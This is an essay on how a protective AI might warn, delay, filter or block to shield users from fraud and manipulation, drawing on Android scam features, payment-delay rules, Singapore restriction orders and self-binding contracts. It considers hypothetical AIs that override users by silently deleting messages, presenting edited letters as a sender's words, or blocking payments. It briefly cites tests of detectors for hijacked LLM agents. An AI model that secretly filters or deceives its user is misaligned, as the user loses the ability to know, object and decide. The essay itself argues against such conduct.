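Metaphilosophical paternalism needs a correct theory, and an AI might sincerely believe a wrong one. An aligned AI tries to help its user, but it may still be wrong about what makes a life go well. If it is also very persuasive, it could talk many people into the same mistake.

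Training could easily produce such an AI. Suppose a developer wants a model to be good at moral philosophy and has professional philosophers grade its arguments. The model will learn to make arguments that philosophers find convincing, which may not be the correct ones. The developer could instead penalise the model whenever it convinces a grader of something provably wrong, and hope that it also becomes less persuasive when it is wrong about other things. But this might not work for questions where nobody can prove the answer.

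Telling the AI to use only accurate claims would not solve the problem either, because an AI with a mistaken view of the good life could argue for that view without saying anything inaccurate.

A friendly manner makes such errors harder to catch. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that Penn State researchers found people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". In *Just the Facts*, dropping most of the rapport did not detectably weaken the AI's arguments, so a protective AI has little reason to charm a user while it argues.

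The AI in case B might wrongly conclude that the movement is bad for the user. It could then say openly that it is arguing against the movement, give its reasons and accept that the user may ignore them. This would not count as manipulation under the tests, and no detector would flag it, because the AI has no hidden aim. But the user might find the argument convincing and leave, losing a community that would have made them happy, and later events would be unlikely to reveal the mistake. If the same AI advised thousands of other members, they would all hear versions of the same bad argument, whereas thousands of worried relatives would at least make different mistakes.

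The AI should therefore be more reluctant to argue for a conclusion when its errors would be hard to discover. In case B, it can rebut false statements that the user can check. It should mostly ask questions about whether the movement's way of life is good, and direct the user to people who know them well, including some who have stayed in the movement and some who have left. If the movement is harmful and the AI can see why, this restraint may mean that a user who might have been talked out of it in eight minutes stays for years.

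## Filtering, delaying and blocking

When a protective AI only warns or argues, the user still receives every message and can act on it immediately. Filters, delays and blocks hold messages back, so they can protect someone who would ignore a warning or is too frightened to follow an argument. But their mistakes also do more harm, and a user may never find out about a message that didn't arrive.

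These measures differ in what the user can find out and what they can undo.

| Measure | What the user can know | What the user can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a message or action | That something is waiting, why, and for how long | Everything except the lost time |
| Hide a message and say so | That the message exists, and usually who sent it | The hiding, by opening the message |
| Hide a message silently | Nothing | Nothing, unless they hear of the message some other way |
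| Summarise or rewrite a message | What the AI chose to keep, and that it made changes, if it labels them | The changes, if the AI keeps the original |
| End a contact | That the call or conversation stopped, and perhaps why | The break, if they can get back in touch |
| Stop an action, such as a payment | That the action did not go through | The stop, if there is an override or another way to pay |

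Summarising a message replaces the sender's words with the AI's. In case B, an AI could reduce the friend's long, affectionate letter to "invites you to a retreat and asks for £50". That removes the flattery along with any sincere kindness. The user loses little if the AI labels the summary and keeps the letter one tap away. But if the AI edits the letter and presents the result as the friend's own words, it deceives the user.

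Ending a contact and blocking an action leave the user exposed in different ways. If the AI hangs up on the caller in case A, the user can still make the transfer, and the fraudster can ring back. If the AI blocks the transfer, the fraudster is still on the line and can suggest another way to pay.

### Android's scam protections

Google has built most of these measures into Android phones and expanded them in October 2026. The mildest is an alert during a phone call. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, an AI model on the phone runs in the background of calls that could be scams. If it finds a scam very likely, the phone shows a notification, makes a sound and vibrates, and the user can tap "End call" or "Not a scam". The feature is off by default, and users who turn it on can switch it off for a single call or for all calls. It beeps every few minutes so the other person knows it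 is running.

Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* explains that the feature alerts the user when it detects speech of a kind fraudsters commonly use, and that it never runs on calls with the user's contacts. It describes an IT professional in California who took a call much like the one in case A. The number looked right, and the caller knew his name and address. When the alert appeared, he hung up, opened his bank's app and found no fraudulent charge. A company's own success story is weak evidence, but this one shows how an alert can work by prompting the user to check.

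Android mostly hides or labels suspicious messages. Google's *Protect yourself with spam & scam detection on your Pixel phone* says that the Google Messages app moves suspected spam into a separate folder, where the user can presumably still read it. In many other chat apps, the phone marks a suspicious notification as a likely scam and offers an explanation. If the user taps "Not a scam", the alerts stop for that conversation for a while. This respects the user's judgment, but a scammer who persuades someone to dismiss one alert can then keep messaging them without setting off another during that time.

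*Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an opt-in "Enhanced protection" mode among the October additions. In this mode, larger AI models in the cloud check conversations with unknown senders for signs of a scammer's intent, and warnings give the user more time and context before they open a link from a number outside their contacts. *Google Messages rolling out Enhanced Protection mode against spam and scams* (Li, 2026) reports that the mode was reaching users by late October.

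Google says its newer models can also detect "romance baiting", in which a scammer builds a relationship over time before proposing a fraudulent investment. Of Android's protections, this is the closest to case B. But several of these protections apply only to strangers, and the friend in case B will be in the user's contacts within a week or two.

Android ends some calls that impersonate the user's bank without asking the user first. According to Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026), the user must have a participating bank's app on the phone and be signed in. When a call seems to come from that bank, Android checks with the app whether the bank is really calling, and ends the call if the app confirms that it isn't. Banks can also list numbers that they never use for outgoing calls, and the phone ends any call from those numbers directly. According to Pogorelec,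 the phone then alerts the user.

Google describes no button for keeping such a call going. That is easier to defend here than it would be for ordinary scam alerts, because the phone relies on the bank's records instead of a guess based on how the caller talks. Mistakes are still possible, for example if a branch rings a customer and the app has no record of it, but the customer can ring the bank back. The protection is also narrow, since a fraudster who rings from an ordinary number and claims to work for the bank would presumably get past it.

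Android also stops some actions during calls with people outside the user's contacts. Google's *Android Security* lists switching off the phone's built-in malware scanner and installing an app from outside the official store for the first time. In December, Google added the phone's developer options to the list, as Sharma (2026) reports in *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates*. Someone who wants to change these settings can do so after hanging up. The block delays an honest user by a minute or so and prevents a scammer from talking the victim through each step.

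Another protection covers people who open a banking app while sharing their screen and on a call with a number they haven't saved. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* says that the phone warns them, offers to end the call and the screen sharing with one tap, and makes them wait 30 seconds before they can continue. The pause is meant to break the "spell" of panic and urgency.

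Google gives large numbers for how often its protections act, but not for how often they are wrong. It blocks or flags more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. If even 1% of those were legitimate, that would be more than 100 million mistakes a month. Sharma reports that a feature for spotting callers who impersonate the user's contacts has flagged more than a million calls since June, which doesn't show how many of them were fake. Google's help page says only that call detection is not 100% accurate.

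Journalists have done what little outside testing exists. Android Authority tried an early version of call detection twice, using a scam script that Google had supplied, and the alert appeared once. In the other attempt, the phone missed part of the script, and the tester got as far as reading out his credit card number. Google said it had avoided more aggressive alerts partly to limit false positives and keep users' trust.

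### Delayed payments

Banks have more experience than phone makers with making people wait. Their concern is "authorised push payment" fraud, in which the victim personally sends the money, as in case A. Since October 2024, a UK bank may hold a payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has tricked the payer. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains that these grounds must rest on facts, not speculation, and that a payment does not qualify merely because it is unusual for the customer. The bank must find the grounds by the end of the next business day.

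The bank must also tell the payer about the delay, the reason for it and anything the payer can do to help settle the matter, with some exceptions, such as when it comes to suspect the payer of taking part in the fraud. It may hold the payment only while it contacts the payer or others who can help it decide, so it cannot routinely wait four days. The bank must reimburse the payer for any late fees or interest the delay causes, but it does not have to compensate them for a missed investment.

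These rules would suit a protective AI well because they require evidence before the delay and an explanation during it, and they hold the protector liable for some of its mistakes.

The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) proposes a simpler rule, under which transfers of ₹10,000 or more to individuals and small businesses would wait one hour whether or not the bank suspected fraud. Payments above that amount make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost, so the rule would exempt small payments and still cover nearly all the losses. During the hour, the payer could cancel for any reason. If the bank found the payment odd, it could explain why and ask the payer to confirm, but it would make the payment if the payer still wanted it.

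The proposal lets payers exempt an urgent payment or a trusted recipient from the wait. The Reserve Bank of India concedes that fraudsters may persuade victims to use this exemption. Removing the exemption would make the delay harder to evade, but would also hold up someone who has to pay for a relative's emergency treatment. One compromise would be to let payers exempt recipients only in advance, so that nobody can add a fraudster during a call.

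There is little direct evidence on how much such delays help. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* reports that losses from this type of fraud over the UK's main instant payment system fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. But that fall followed a rule requiring banks to reimburse victims, and Frontier Economics left the law on delays out of its evaluation. Its *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that stronger fraud controls seem to have made some payments more cumbersome, but there was limited evidence of material wider harm to consumers or businesses.

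The Financial Conduct Authority expects banks to record whether each delayed payment eventually went through. Those records could help to estimate how often banks delay legitimate payments, but only roughly, because some fraudulent payments will also go through when victims insist on paying.

Even without good data, there is a strong argument that delay is often the mildest measure that will work in a case like A. The caller needs the user to act before checking, and a delay gives the user time to check. The AI doesn't have to prove that the caller is lying or persuade a frightened person. The user still sees everything and makes the final decision. If the AI is wrong, a legitimate payment arrives an hour late. A warning is milder, but a fraudster on the line can tell the user to dismiss it.

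A pause alone may not help, however. The forced pause that Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested did no better than a plain warning. Google says its 30-second pause and accompanying warning have helped thousands of people in the UK end dangerous calls, but without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much the pause contributed. A pause that short also lets a fraudster keep reassuring the user until it ends. A delay should probably be long enough for the user to hang up and ring the bank, and the AI should suggest that they do.

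Delay helps much less in case B. The friend is in no hurry, and a user who has wanted since the summer to give money to the movement will still want to tomorrow.

### When the user still wants to pay

Some victims of fraud keep paying for years. Mothership (2026) reports that a 75-year-old woman in Singapore lost around S$600,000 over three to four years to a man who claimed to be Elon Musk and said he needed help saving his business. She stopped paying only when the police restricted her bank accounts.

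The police had gained this power in July 2025. *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, explains that an officer may order banks to stop someone's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit if the officer reasonably believes the person will otherwise send money to a scammer. The order is a last resort, used after attempts to convince the person have failed. It lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times. The person can ask for money for daily expenses and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, but the order stays in force during the appeal.

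This goes beyond soft paternalism if the person has heard all the facts and still wants to pay. One could reply that someone who believes Elon Musk needs their savings has not taken in the facts, so their choice is not fully voluntary. That may well be true of the woman in Singapore, but a protector could say the same about the convert in case B.

Singapore's police have used the power sparingly, issuing 12 orders by mid-February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in force, and the police had lifted one because the person no longer seemed to be at risk. The other two had ended because they reached the maximum number of extensions, so even a block of about six months may not be long enough to change someone's mind. Ten of the 12 people asked for access to money for living expenses, and the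 police approved these requests. Banks could in principle allow small payments automatically so that people wouldn't have to ask, but they said this would require major system changes, and the government decided not to make it a priority.

This measure would be much harder to justify for a protective AI than for the police, because the user would have no commissioner to appeal to and the AI would be judging its own accusations.

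### Silent filtering

With all the measures described so far, the user can see that something has happened, such as a call ending or a payment not going through. A silent filter works without the user's knowledge. It interrupts nobody, causes no warning fatigue and gives a persuasive fraudster no second chance through a spam folder. But even if it removed nothing but fraud for a year, it would still fail the disclosure test, because a user who found out would have good grounds to feel betrayed.

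Instead of secretly deleting the messages, the AI could have moved them to a folder and shown the user a count, with hardly any loss of protection. Secrecy mainly stops the user from objecting, and users have good reason to resent that even if they would have agreed with every deletion.

Silent filtering can also mislead the user, because people draw conclusions from messages they don't receive. If the AI removes a sister's messages because they mention money, the user may decide that she has stopped writing because she is angry. The user cannot correct this mistake because nothing shows that messages were removed. The user also cannot confirm that the filter works well, since the inbox looks normal either way.

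The AI does not have to announce every message it removes. Most people know that their email provider filters spam, and few want to hear about each message. A filter is acceptable if the user knows it exists, knows roughly what it removes and can look through what it has removed. For extremely dangerous messages, the AI might show only the sender and the reason for removing them.

### Filters and moral progress

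Filters that detect fraud accurately could still do damage if everyone used them to screen opinions. Wei Dai raised this worry in his 2021 exchange with Christiano, who had suggested that in a world of powerful AI, automated systems would read most messages first and tell the recipient what effect each was meant to have.

Dai imagined that Christiano's AI might detect an attack by modelling what Dai would naturally say and treating anything unusual as a sign that an AI had corrupted Dai and was using him to corrupt others. The model would also have to predict how people naturally change their minds. If Dai reached a surprising moral conclusion by honest thought and wanted to discuss it, his own AI might warn him that raising it would make Christiano's AI more suspicious and could get him blocked, so he might decide to keep quiet.

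If everyone has such a filter, moral and philosophical progress will depend less on what people think than on what the filters expect and let through. A filter built in 1700 from what respectable people then said about slavery would probably have flagged the early abolitionists. Dai adds that such errors could become permanent. To fix a bad filter, people have to persuade each other that it is bad, and the filter may flag those arguments as another attack.

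Christiano replied that he expected filtering to be a small part of the defence. People would mostly ignore strangers, and anyone who wanted their attention would have to accept legal liability or put down a deposit. The sender would lose the deposit if the recipient would judge on reflection that the message had been harmful. Attackers would then lose money even if defenders caught only some of their attempts, or caught them late.

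Deposits would work well against the fraudster in case A, who needs to make thousands of cheap calls. They would help less in case B, because a friend who sincerely believes in the movement might happily put down a deposit, and the user in September would say that no harm had been done. Deposits could even make Dai's problem worse. New moral ideas often seem harmful at first, so people who voice them would risk more money than people who repeat accepted views.

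Christiano also preferred to judge a message by its effects rather than by whether an AI had corrupted the speaker. If a message would give the user a false belief, the AI can explain the error. If it contains a threat, the AI can help the user follow whatever policy on threats they prefer. A strange but sound argument for abolition would get through such a filter because it would not mislead the user.

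This is a much better design than a filter for unusual opinions, but it requires the AI to know what counts as a mistake. In Dai's example of a conversation tuned to convert the listener, the listener and their AI may both be unable to detect the philosophical error. Christiano granted that his proposal would then look a lot like the filter Dai had described.

Christiano's remaining suggestion was that people put off their hardest moral questions until the most dangerous period of technological change is over, and tell their AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. He doubted that people would do this, since they might keep arguing online and tell their AIs not to protect them from the results. He also asked whether communities could trust each other again afterwards, as they would need to before they could correct a bad filter together.

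Dai's objection is weak against the protections in case A, since blocking fake bank calls does not hinder moral progress. It is much stronger against an AI that screens the friend's religious or political views in case B. A protective AI could therefore filter fraud strictly and let opinions through, adding at most a note about a factual error. Manipulators who work through opinions would then reach the user more often. Even notes could discourage unusual ideas if people avoided saying things that might attract one, but a reader who sees both the message and the note can at least decide that the note is wrong.

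### People shielded by someone else's choice

In the cases so far, users chose their own protection, but often somebody else will choose it for them. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, considers the most worrying version in his 2025 post *Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000*. Parents who dislike how their culture is changing have always been able to homeschool their children and choose what they read, but the children eventually grow up and meet the wider world. Shlegeris thinks AI could make cultural change both more frightening and much easier to shut out, so some communities might keep their present beliefs for a very long time.

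Parents who shield a child from the internet may mean well, and if AI systems become very good at persuasion, their fears may be right. Even Mill's argument against paternalism did not extend to children. But a parent may be unable to tell corruption from learning. Dai makes a similar point about adults, who might ask their AIs to protect them from "value drift", which could also keep them from discovering that they were wrong.

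A shielded child is in a worse position than an adult with a filter, because only the parents know what the AI removes. A folder of hidden messages doesn't help the child if only the parents can open it. The child also has nothing to compare the filtered world with, so they have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

The same arrangement could trap adults. In case B, the movement might offer its new member a free protective AI that labels worried messages from relatives as hostile and hides them. The AI would be doing what many protective AIs do, and the member might be grateful for the peace.

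A government could enforce limits on such shielding, but Shlegeris finds central enforcement illiberal, and it would give the government a say over what every family may hear. A more modest rule would treat a child's filter as a long delay, loosening it as the child grew older and ending it at adulthood, when the child could read whatever the AI had withheld. But an 18-year-old who has grown up behind the filter may ask to keep it, and the filter will have helped form that wish.

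## How strong a response a given risk justifies

A warning, a delay or a block does harm when the AI is wrong, so whether it is justified depends partly on how often that happens. An AI that catches nearly every manipulator can still be wrong about most of the people it accuses if manipulators are rare.

### When protection pays

Let p be the share of conversations that are manipulative, b the average harm an intervention prevents in those conversations, and c the average harm it does in honest ones. Intervening does more good than harm when p·b > (1 − p)·c, or equivalently, when p > c/(b + c).

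Doctors face a similar choice when they are unsure whether a patient is ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic answer. If the benefit of treating a sick patient is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one, the doctor should treat once the probability of illness exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

The warden experiment provides figures for b and c. The warden prevented 35.0 manipulator successes per 100 manipulative conversations, but users made 8.6 fewer appropriate decisions per 100 honest ones. If a manipulator's success is k times as bad as the loss of one appropriate decision, the warden breaks even when the manipulative share of conversations is 8.6/(35.0k + 8.6). That share is about 20% if k is 1, 2.4% if k is 10 and 0.25% if k is 100. In the simulated conversations, the warden prevented 22.3 successes per 100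 manipulative conversations and led to 14.8 fewer appropriate decisions per 100 honest ones, so the break-even shares are higher, at 40%, 6.2% and 0.66% for the same values of k.

In the hiring task, k is close to 1, because a user fooled by a manipulator and a user put off by a false alarm both end up with the weaker candidate. The warden prevented only 19 successes per 100 there and damaged honest conversations more than it did on average. At least 31% of hiring conversations would have to be manipulative for the warden to do more good than harm. In case A, a false alarm may lead to a phone call to the bank, while a fraud costs the user's savings, so k could easily be in the hundreds.

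These calculations assume that all successes are equally harmful and that the laboratory rates hold elsewhere, but they may not. Half of each participant's conversations were manipulative, and someone who meets a manipulator once a year may respond differently to a warning. Manipulators who expect a warden would probably succeed more often. The figure of 8.6 is also imprecise because it comes from only 120 people. If the true loss were twice as large, the break-even share for k = 10 would rise from 2.4% to 4.7%. But some of the "lost" decisions did no harm.

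Nobody has a good estimate of p either. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 by their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. They found moderate or severe potential of any kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

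These figures give a sense of scale, but they are not rates of manipulation, because the most common way of distorting beliefs was to agree too readily with what the user already thought. The warden would break even with k at about 3 if 8% of conversations were manipulative, about 24 if 1% were, and about 320 if 0.076% were. A protective AI should therefore be more willing to intervene where manipulation is common or the stakes are high.

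Developers can't estimate the harm by asking users how a conversation went. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

### How often an alarm is right

The overall share of manipulative conversations helps a developer decide whether to run a warden at all. Once the AI has flagged a message, the relevant figure is the probability that the message is manipulative, which falls as manipulation becomes rarer.

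Suppose 1 message in 1,000 is manipulative, and a detector catches 95% of manipulative messages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 messages, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 999, so only about 9% of its flags are correct.

If a share p of messages are manipulative, and a detector catches a share t of those and flags a share f of the honest ones, the share of its flags that are correct is t·p/(t·p + f·(1 − p)). The table applies this formula to the example and to two real detectors.

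| Detector | Manipulative cases caught | Honest cases flagged | Flags that are right if 1 case in 10 is manipulative | If 1 in 100 | If 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 1% | 91% | 49% | 9% |
| A detector of scam conversations | 98.4% | 2.7% | 80% | 27% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 looking for any hidden agenda | 73% | 10% | 45% | 7% | 0.7% |

In the main test in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026), 96.9% of the scam detector's flags were right, but 128 of the 278 conversations were scams. The detector wrongly flagged 4 of the 150 honest conversations, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0% to 6.7%. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were a scam, between 1.4% and 9% of its flags would be right.

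The GPT-5.4 figures come from *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026), which tested whether language models could spot hidden agendas such as covert advertising or invented consensus. GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than the older GPT-4.1 but missed more of the agendas. The test was easier than case B would be, because each agenda was plainly visible in a single reply.

A detector's error rate also depends on which honest messages it checks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of software designed to detect AI agents under an attacker's control. When 2% of cases were attacks, one detector raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. Several detectors flagged difficult harmless cases more often than ordinary ones. For a protective AI, difficult harmless cases include messages from a warm friend with strong opinions.

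Checking facts outside the conversation can prevent many false alarms. The scam detector has a component that looks up the phone numbers, links and company names a sender gives. Without this component, the detector caught just as many scams, but its false-alarm rate rose from 2.7% to 6.7%. Android uses the same kind of evidence when it checks with a bank's app whether the bank is really calling.

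### Why blocking needs more certainty than warning

Stronger measures usually prevent more harm in manipulative conversations and do more harm in honest ones. Suppose a successful fraud does 100 units of harm, and three responses have the effects below. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever each stronger response adds a little protection but does much more harm to honest callers.

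| Measure | Harm prevented if the caller is a fraudster | Harm done if the caller is honest | Better than doing nothing if the chance of fraud exceeds | Better than the measure above it if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 50 | 1 | 2% | – |
| Delay | 80 | 5 | 6% | 12% |
| Block | 95 | 40 | 30% | 70% |

If a flag has a 9% chance of being right, the AI should warn the user. At 50%, blocking is better than doing nothing, but delaying is better still. A block prevents 15 more units of harm than a delay if the caller is a fraudster but does 35 more if the caller is honest, so blocking is better than delaying only when the chance of fraud exceeds 35/(15 + 35), or 70%. A developer who compares blocking only with doing nothing will therefore often block when the AI should have chosen a delay.

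The thresholds depend on circumstances. If the fraudster has told the user to dismiss any warnings, a warning might prevent only 10 units of harm. Delay would then be the better choice when the chance of fraud is above about 5%, so a 9% chance would justify it.

Doctors can also order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the higher one, and tests first in between. A protective AI can similarly delay a payment while the user rings the bank. After that call, the chance of fraud is usually close to 0 or 100%, so the AI rarely has to block a payment on a guess.

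### What the calculation leaves out

An intervention can do more good than harm on average and still wrong the person it protects. Someone who decides to lend money to an unreliable friend may object if the AI blocks the loan, even if the friend would never have repaid it, because the decision was the lender's to make.

One response is to count lost autonomy as a harm of size a, which the user suffers whether or not the AI is right. Intervening is then better than doing nothing when p·b is greater than (1 − p)·c + a. In the invented example, blocking becomes better than doing nothing at p = 30% if a is 0 and at p = 52% if a is 30. If a is above 95, blocking is worse than doing nothing even when the AI is certain. For an accurate warning, a may even be negative, since the user would otherwise be choosing on the basis of a lie.

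People will disagree about the size of a, the loss of autonomy. Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients give the harms of treatment more or less weight than the harms of disease, and a protective AI could let its users do something similar. But if the loss of autonomy is weighed against the benefits of interfering, a large enough benefit can outweigh it, and the AI would be allowed to lie to its user when the stakes were high enough. A company that wanted to interfere could also justify it by raising its estimate of the harm from manipulation.

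Another response is to rule out some acts however likely or large the harm they would prevent. The law in England and Wales does this to some extent. Part 1 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, *Persons who lack capacity*, requires others to assume that a person can make their own decisions unless there is proof that they cannot, and an unwise decision is not enough to prove it. A likely loss of £50,000 therefore does not by itself entitle anyone to take over the decision.

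A fixed limit also guards against miscalculation. The estimates of p above differ by a factor of about a hundred, but errors in p can't affect a rule that doesn't depend on it. However, a strict limit has to hold even when the AI is almost certain that its user is about to lose everything. It also depends heavily on whether a decision is really the user's own. This is the question in Feinberg's soft paternalism, and it is hard to answer when a caller has just terrified the user.

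The limit has to apply to the AI's own conduct. If the limit were meant to minimise the total loss of autonomy, it would allow the AI to deceive its user once to stop a fraudster from deceiving them ten times.

Public health ethics offers a middle course, which is to use the least intrusive means that will work. Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, reject both the view that health always comes before privacy and the view that liberty always comes before health. They propose five conditions for overriding a value such as liberty:

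- **Effectiveness:** the measure will probably achieve its goal.
- **Proportionality:** its likely benefits outweigh the values it infringes.
- **Necessity:** no less troubling policy would achieve the goal.
- **Least infringement:** the measure interferes no more than it has to.
- **Public justification:** those responsible explain the measure to the people it affects, whenever possible.

For example, Childress and colleagues would prefer that health officials offer tuberculosis patients incentives to finish their treatment rather than detain them. Anyone who favours detention has to give good reasons for thinking it necessary, but does not always have to try the milder policy first and see it fail. This last point matters in case A, where the user might lose their savings if a warning fails.

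Public health is an imperfect comparison because a tuberculosis patient who stops treatment can infect other people, while a user who falls for a fraud mostly harms themselves. The case for overriding the user's choice is therefore weaker. A closer model is the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, in its rules on restraining people who cannot make a decision for themselves. Whoever restrains such a person must reasonably believe that it is necessary to prevent harm to them, and the restraint must be proportionate to the harm's likelihood (roughly p) and seriousness (roughly b).

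"The least intrusive means that will work" is also ambiguous, because measures work to different degrees. In the invented example, a warning prevents half the harm and a block nearly all of it. If preventing half counts as working, the AI may never go beyond a warning. If only the best available protection counts, it will often have to block. The test in the Mental Capacity Act is whether a less restrictive option would be *as effective*, and a warning usually would not be. The AI therefore still has to compare neighbouring measures and judge whether the extra protection is worth the extra interference.

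A sensible policy uses all three ideas. It can rule out deceiving the user and interfering in secret, since the AI almost always has an open alternative. Among open measures, the AI should start with the mildest one likely to work and move to a stronger one only if the added protection justifies it.

### Applying this to the two cases

In case A, the user has minutes to decide and may never recover the money, while a short delay is easy to reverse. This favours delaying the transfer on fairly modest evidence and blocking it only after a check has confirmed the fraud. Blocks that the user cannot override should be rarer still. Singapore's 12 restriction orders are very few for a country that recorded about 46,600 scam cases in 2023, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Introduction of the Protection From Scams Bill* (2024).

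In case B, the AI cannot complete the sum, because the user in September sees as a benefit what they would have called a harm in January. The AI could also count the user's conversion twice, first as evidence of manipulation and then as the harm that manipulation had caused. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the medical rule fails in the same way when doctors define a disease by the outcome they want to prevent.

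Case B gives the AI plenty of time. The scam detector was also tested on 83 real romance frauds with a median length of 469 messages, and it flagged half of them within the first six messages. An AI that becomes suspicious this early can ask questions and collect more evidence before it considers a stronger response. But the test included no honest courtships, so it doesn't show how many of those the detector would wrongly flag.

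| Measure | Certainty needed | Severity of the harm | Reversibility of a mistake | Time available | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn or ask a question | Low | Moderate | The user can ignore it | Enough to read a sentence | Yes, immediately | Yes, about something the user can check |
| Argue back | Moderate, with evidence to cite | Moderate | The user may keep a false belief | Enough to check the argument | Briefly | Against false statements of fact |
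| Delay | Modest | Serious or hard to undo | Only time is lost | Enough for a check before the harm occurs | Yes, long enough to ring the bank | Perhaps for an unusually large gift |
| Move messages to a visible folder | High | Serious | The user can open the folder | The messages can wait | For further messages from the caller | No |
| Block, with an override | Very high | Severe and hard to undo | The user can lift the block | Too little for a delay to help, or a check has already confirmed the fraud | If the bank says it is not calling | No |
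| Block, with no override | Near certainty, after milder measures have failed | Ruinous | Only an outside reviewer can lift the block | Enough for a review | Only by a bank or the police, with a right of appeal | No |

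## Consent given in advance: how it works and what experience shows

A delay or a block is hardest to justify when the user objects. But people can sometimes foresee that they will object, and want the protection anyway. Someone who has read about bank fraud might tell a protective AI in advance to hold any large transfer they make during a call from a stranger, however sure they sound at the time. Dworkin's definition of paternalism does not cover interference that the person has agreed to. Such an instruction could therefore permit an AI to do things it otherwise should not, at least if the agreement still counts after the user changes their mind.

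### The parts of a Ulysses contract

Advance consent meant to hold even if the person later objects is called a Ulysses contract, after an episode in Homer's *Odyssey*. The Sirens lure sailors to their deaths by singing, and Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) wants to hear them and survive. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. When the Sirens flatter him and promise him knowledge, he signals to the crew to free him, but they tie him tighter. They release him once the ship is out of earshot.

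The economist Thomas Schelling saw such arrangements as a contest between a person's present and later selves, in which the present self has the advantage of moving first. *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice* (1984) describes a clinic in Denver where people addicted to cocaine could write a letter confessing their drug use, which the clinic would mail if a random test found cocaine. A doctor, for example, might address the letter to his licensing board. Unlike Odysseus, who removed the option of giving in, the doctor can still take cocaine, but a positive test could ruin his career.

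The philosopher Jon Elster set a stricter condition in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). To bind themselves, people have to set something going in the outside world, so a user's firm resolution never to trust callers is not enough. Arranging for their bank to hold certain payments would meet the condition. A protective AI that the user can uninstall in ten seconds is a rather weak constraint. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster added that constitutions, which people often describe as self-binding, may be attempts to bind others. A son who sets up a protective AI on his mother's phone without asking her is also binding someone else.

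Anyone drafting a Ulysses contract has to settle who consents, to what, what triggers it, who decides that the trigger has occurred, how the person can revoke it and when it ends. Two modern schemes show how much the answers can vary. The Netherlands lets psychiatric patients write a "self-binding directive", in which they consent in advance to compulsory care during a future crisis. In Britain, people can use GAMSTOP to bar themselves from gambling online. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023), which compares three countries, is the main source for the Dutch requirements below.

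| Part | Odysseus | Dutch self-binding directive | GAMSTOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who consents | Odysseus, before he can hear the Sirens | A patient aged 16 or over, after an independent doctor has checked their mental capacity | Anyone in the UK who registers |
| To what | Staying tied, with tighter ropes if he struggles | The compulsory treatment that the directive specifies | Refusal by every licensed online gambling company |
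| What sets it off | His plea for release | Circumstances that the directive describes, such as early signs of mania | Any attempt to gamble with one of those companies |
| Who judges | The crew | A court | Nobody, since software matches personal details |
| How to revoke it | Impossible within earshot | Impossible in the circumstances it covers | Impossible during the chosen period |
| When it ends | Out of earshot | After the maximum duration it sets, or once its conditions for stopping apply | After six months, one year or five years, if the person then asks and waits a day |

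Ulysses' plan depends on the wax in his crew's ears as much as on the ropes that hold him, because the Sirens can't persuade a crew that can't hear them. An AI that listens to a fraudster's call lacks this protection, and a clever caller may be able to persuade it as well as the user. GAMSTOP, the UK's self-exclusion scheme for online gambling, avoids this problem because nobody has to judge whether to enforce the exclusion. A contract for a protective AI would be safer if it depended on facts that a caller can't dispute, such as whether the user has paid this recipient before.

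### Self-binding in psychiatry

Bipolar disorder is the standard medical case for a Ulysses contract. People with the illness alternate between long periods of good health and episodes of mania or depression, when they may refuse treatment. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, argue that someone who knows mania will almost certainly do them enormous damage may rationally want trusted people to enforce treatment, even though enforcing it can be traumatic.

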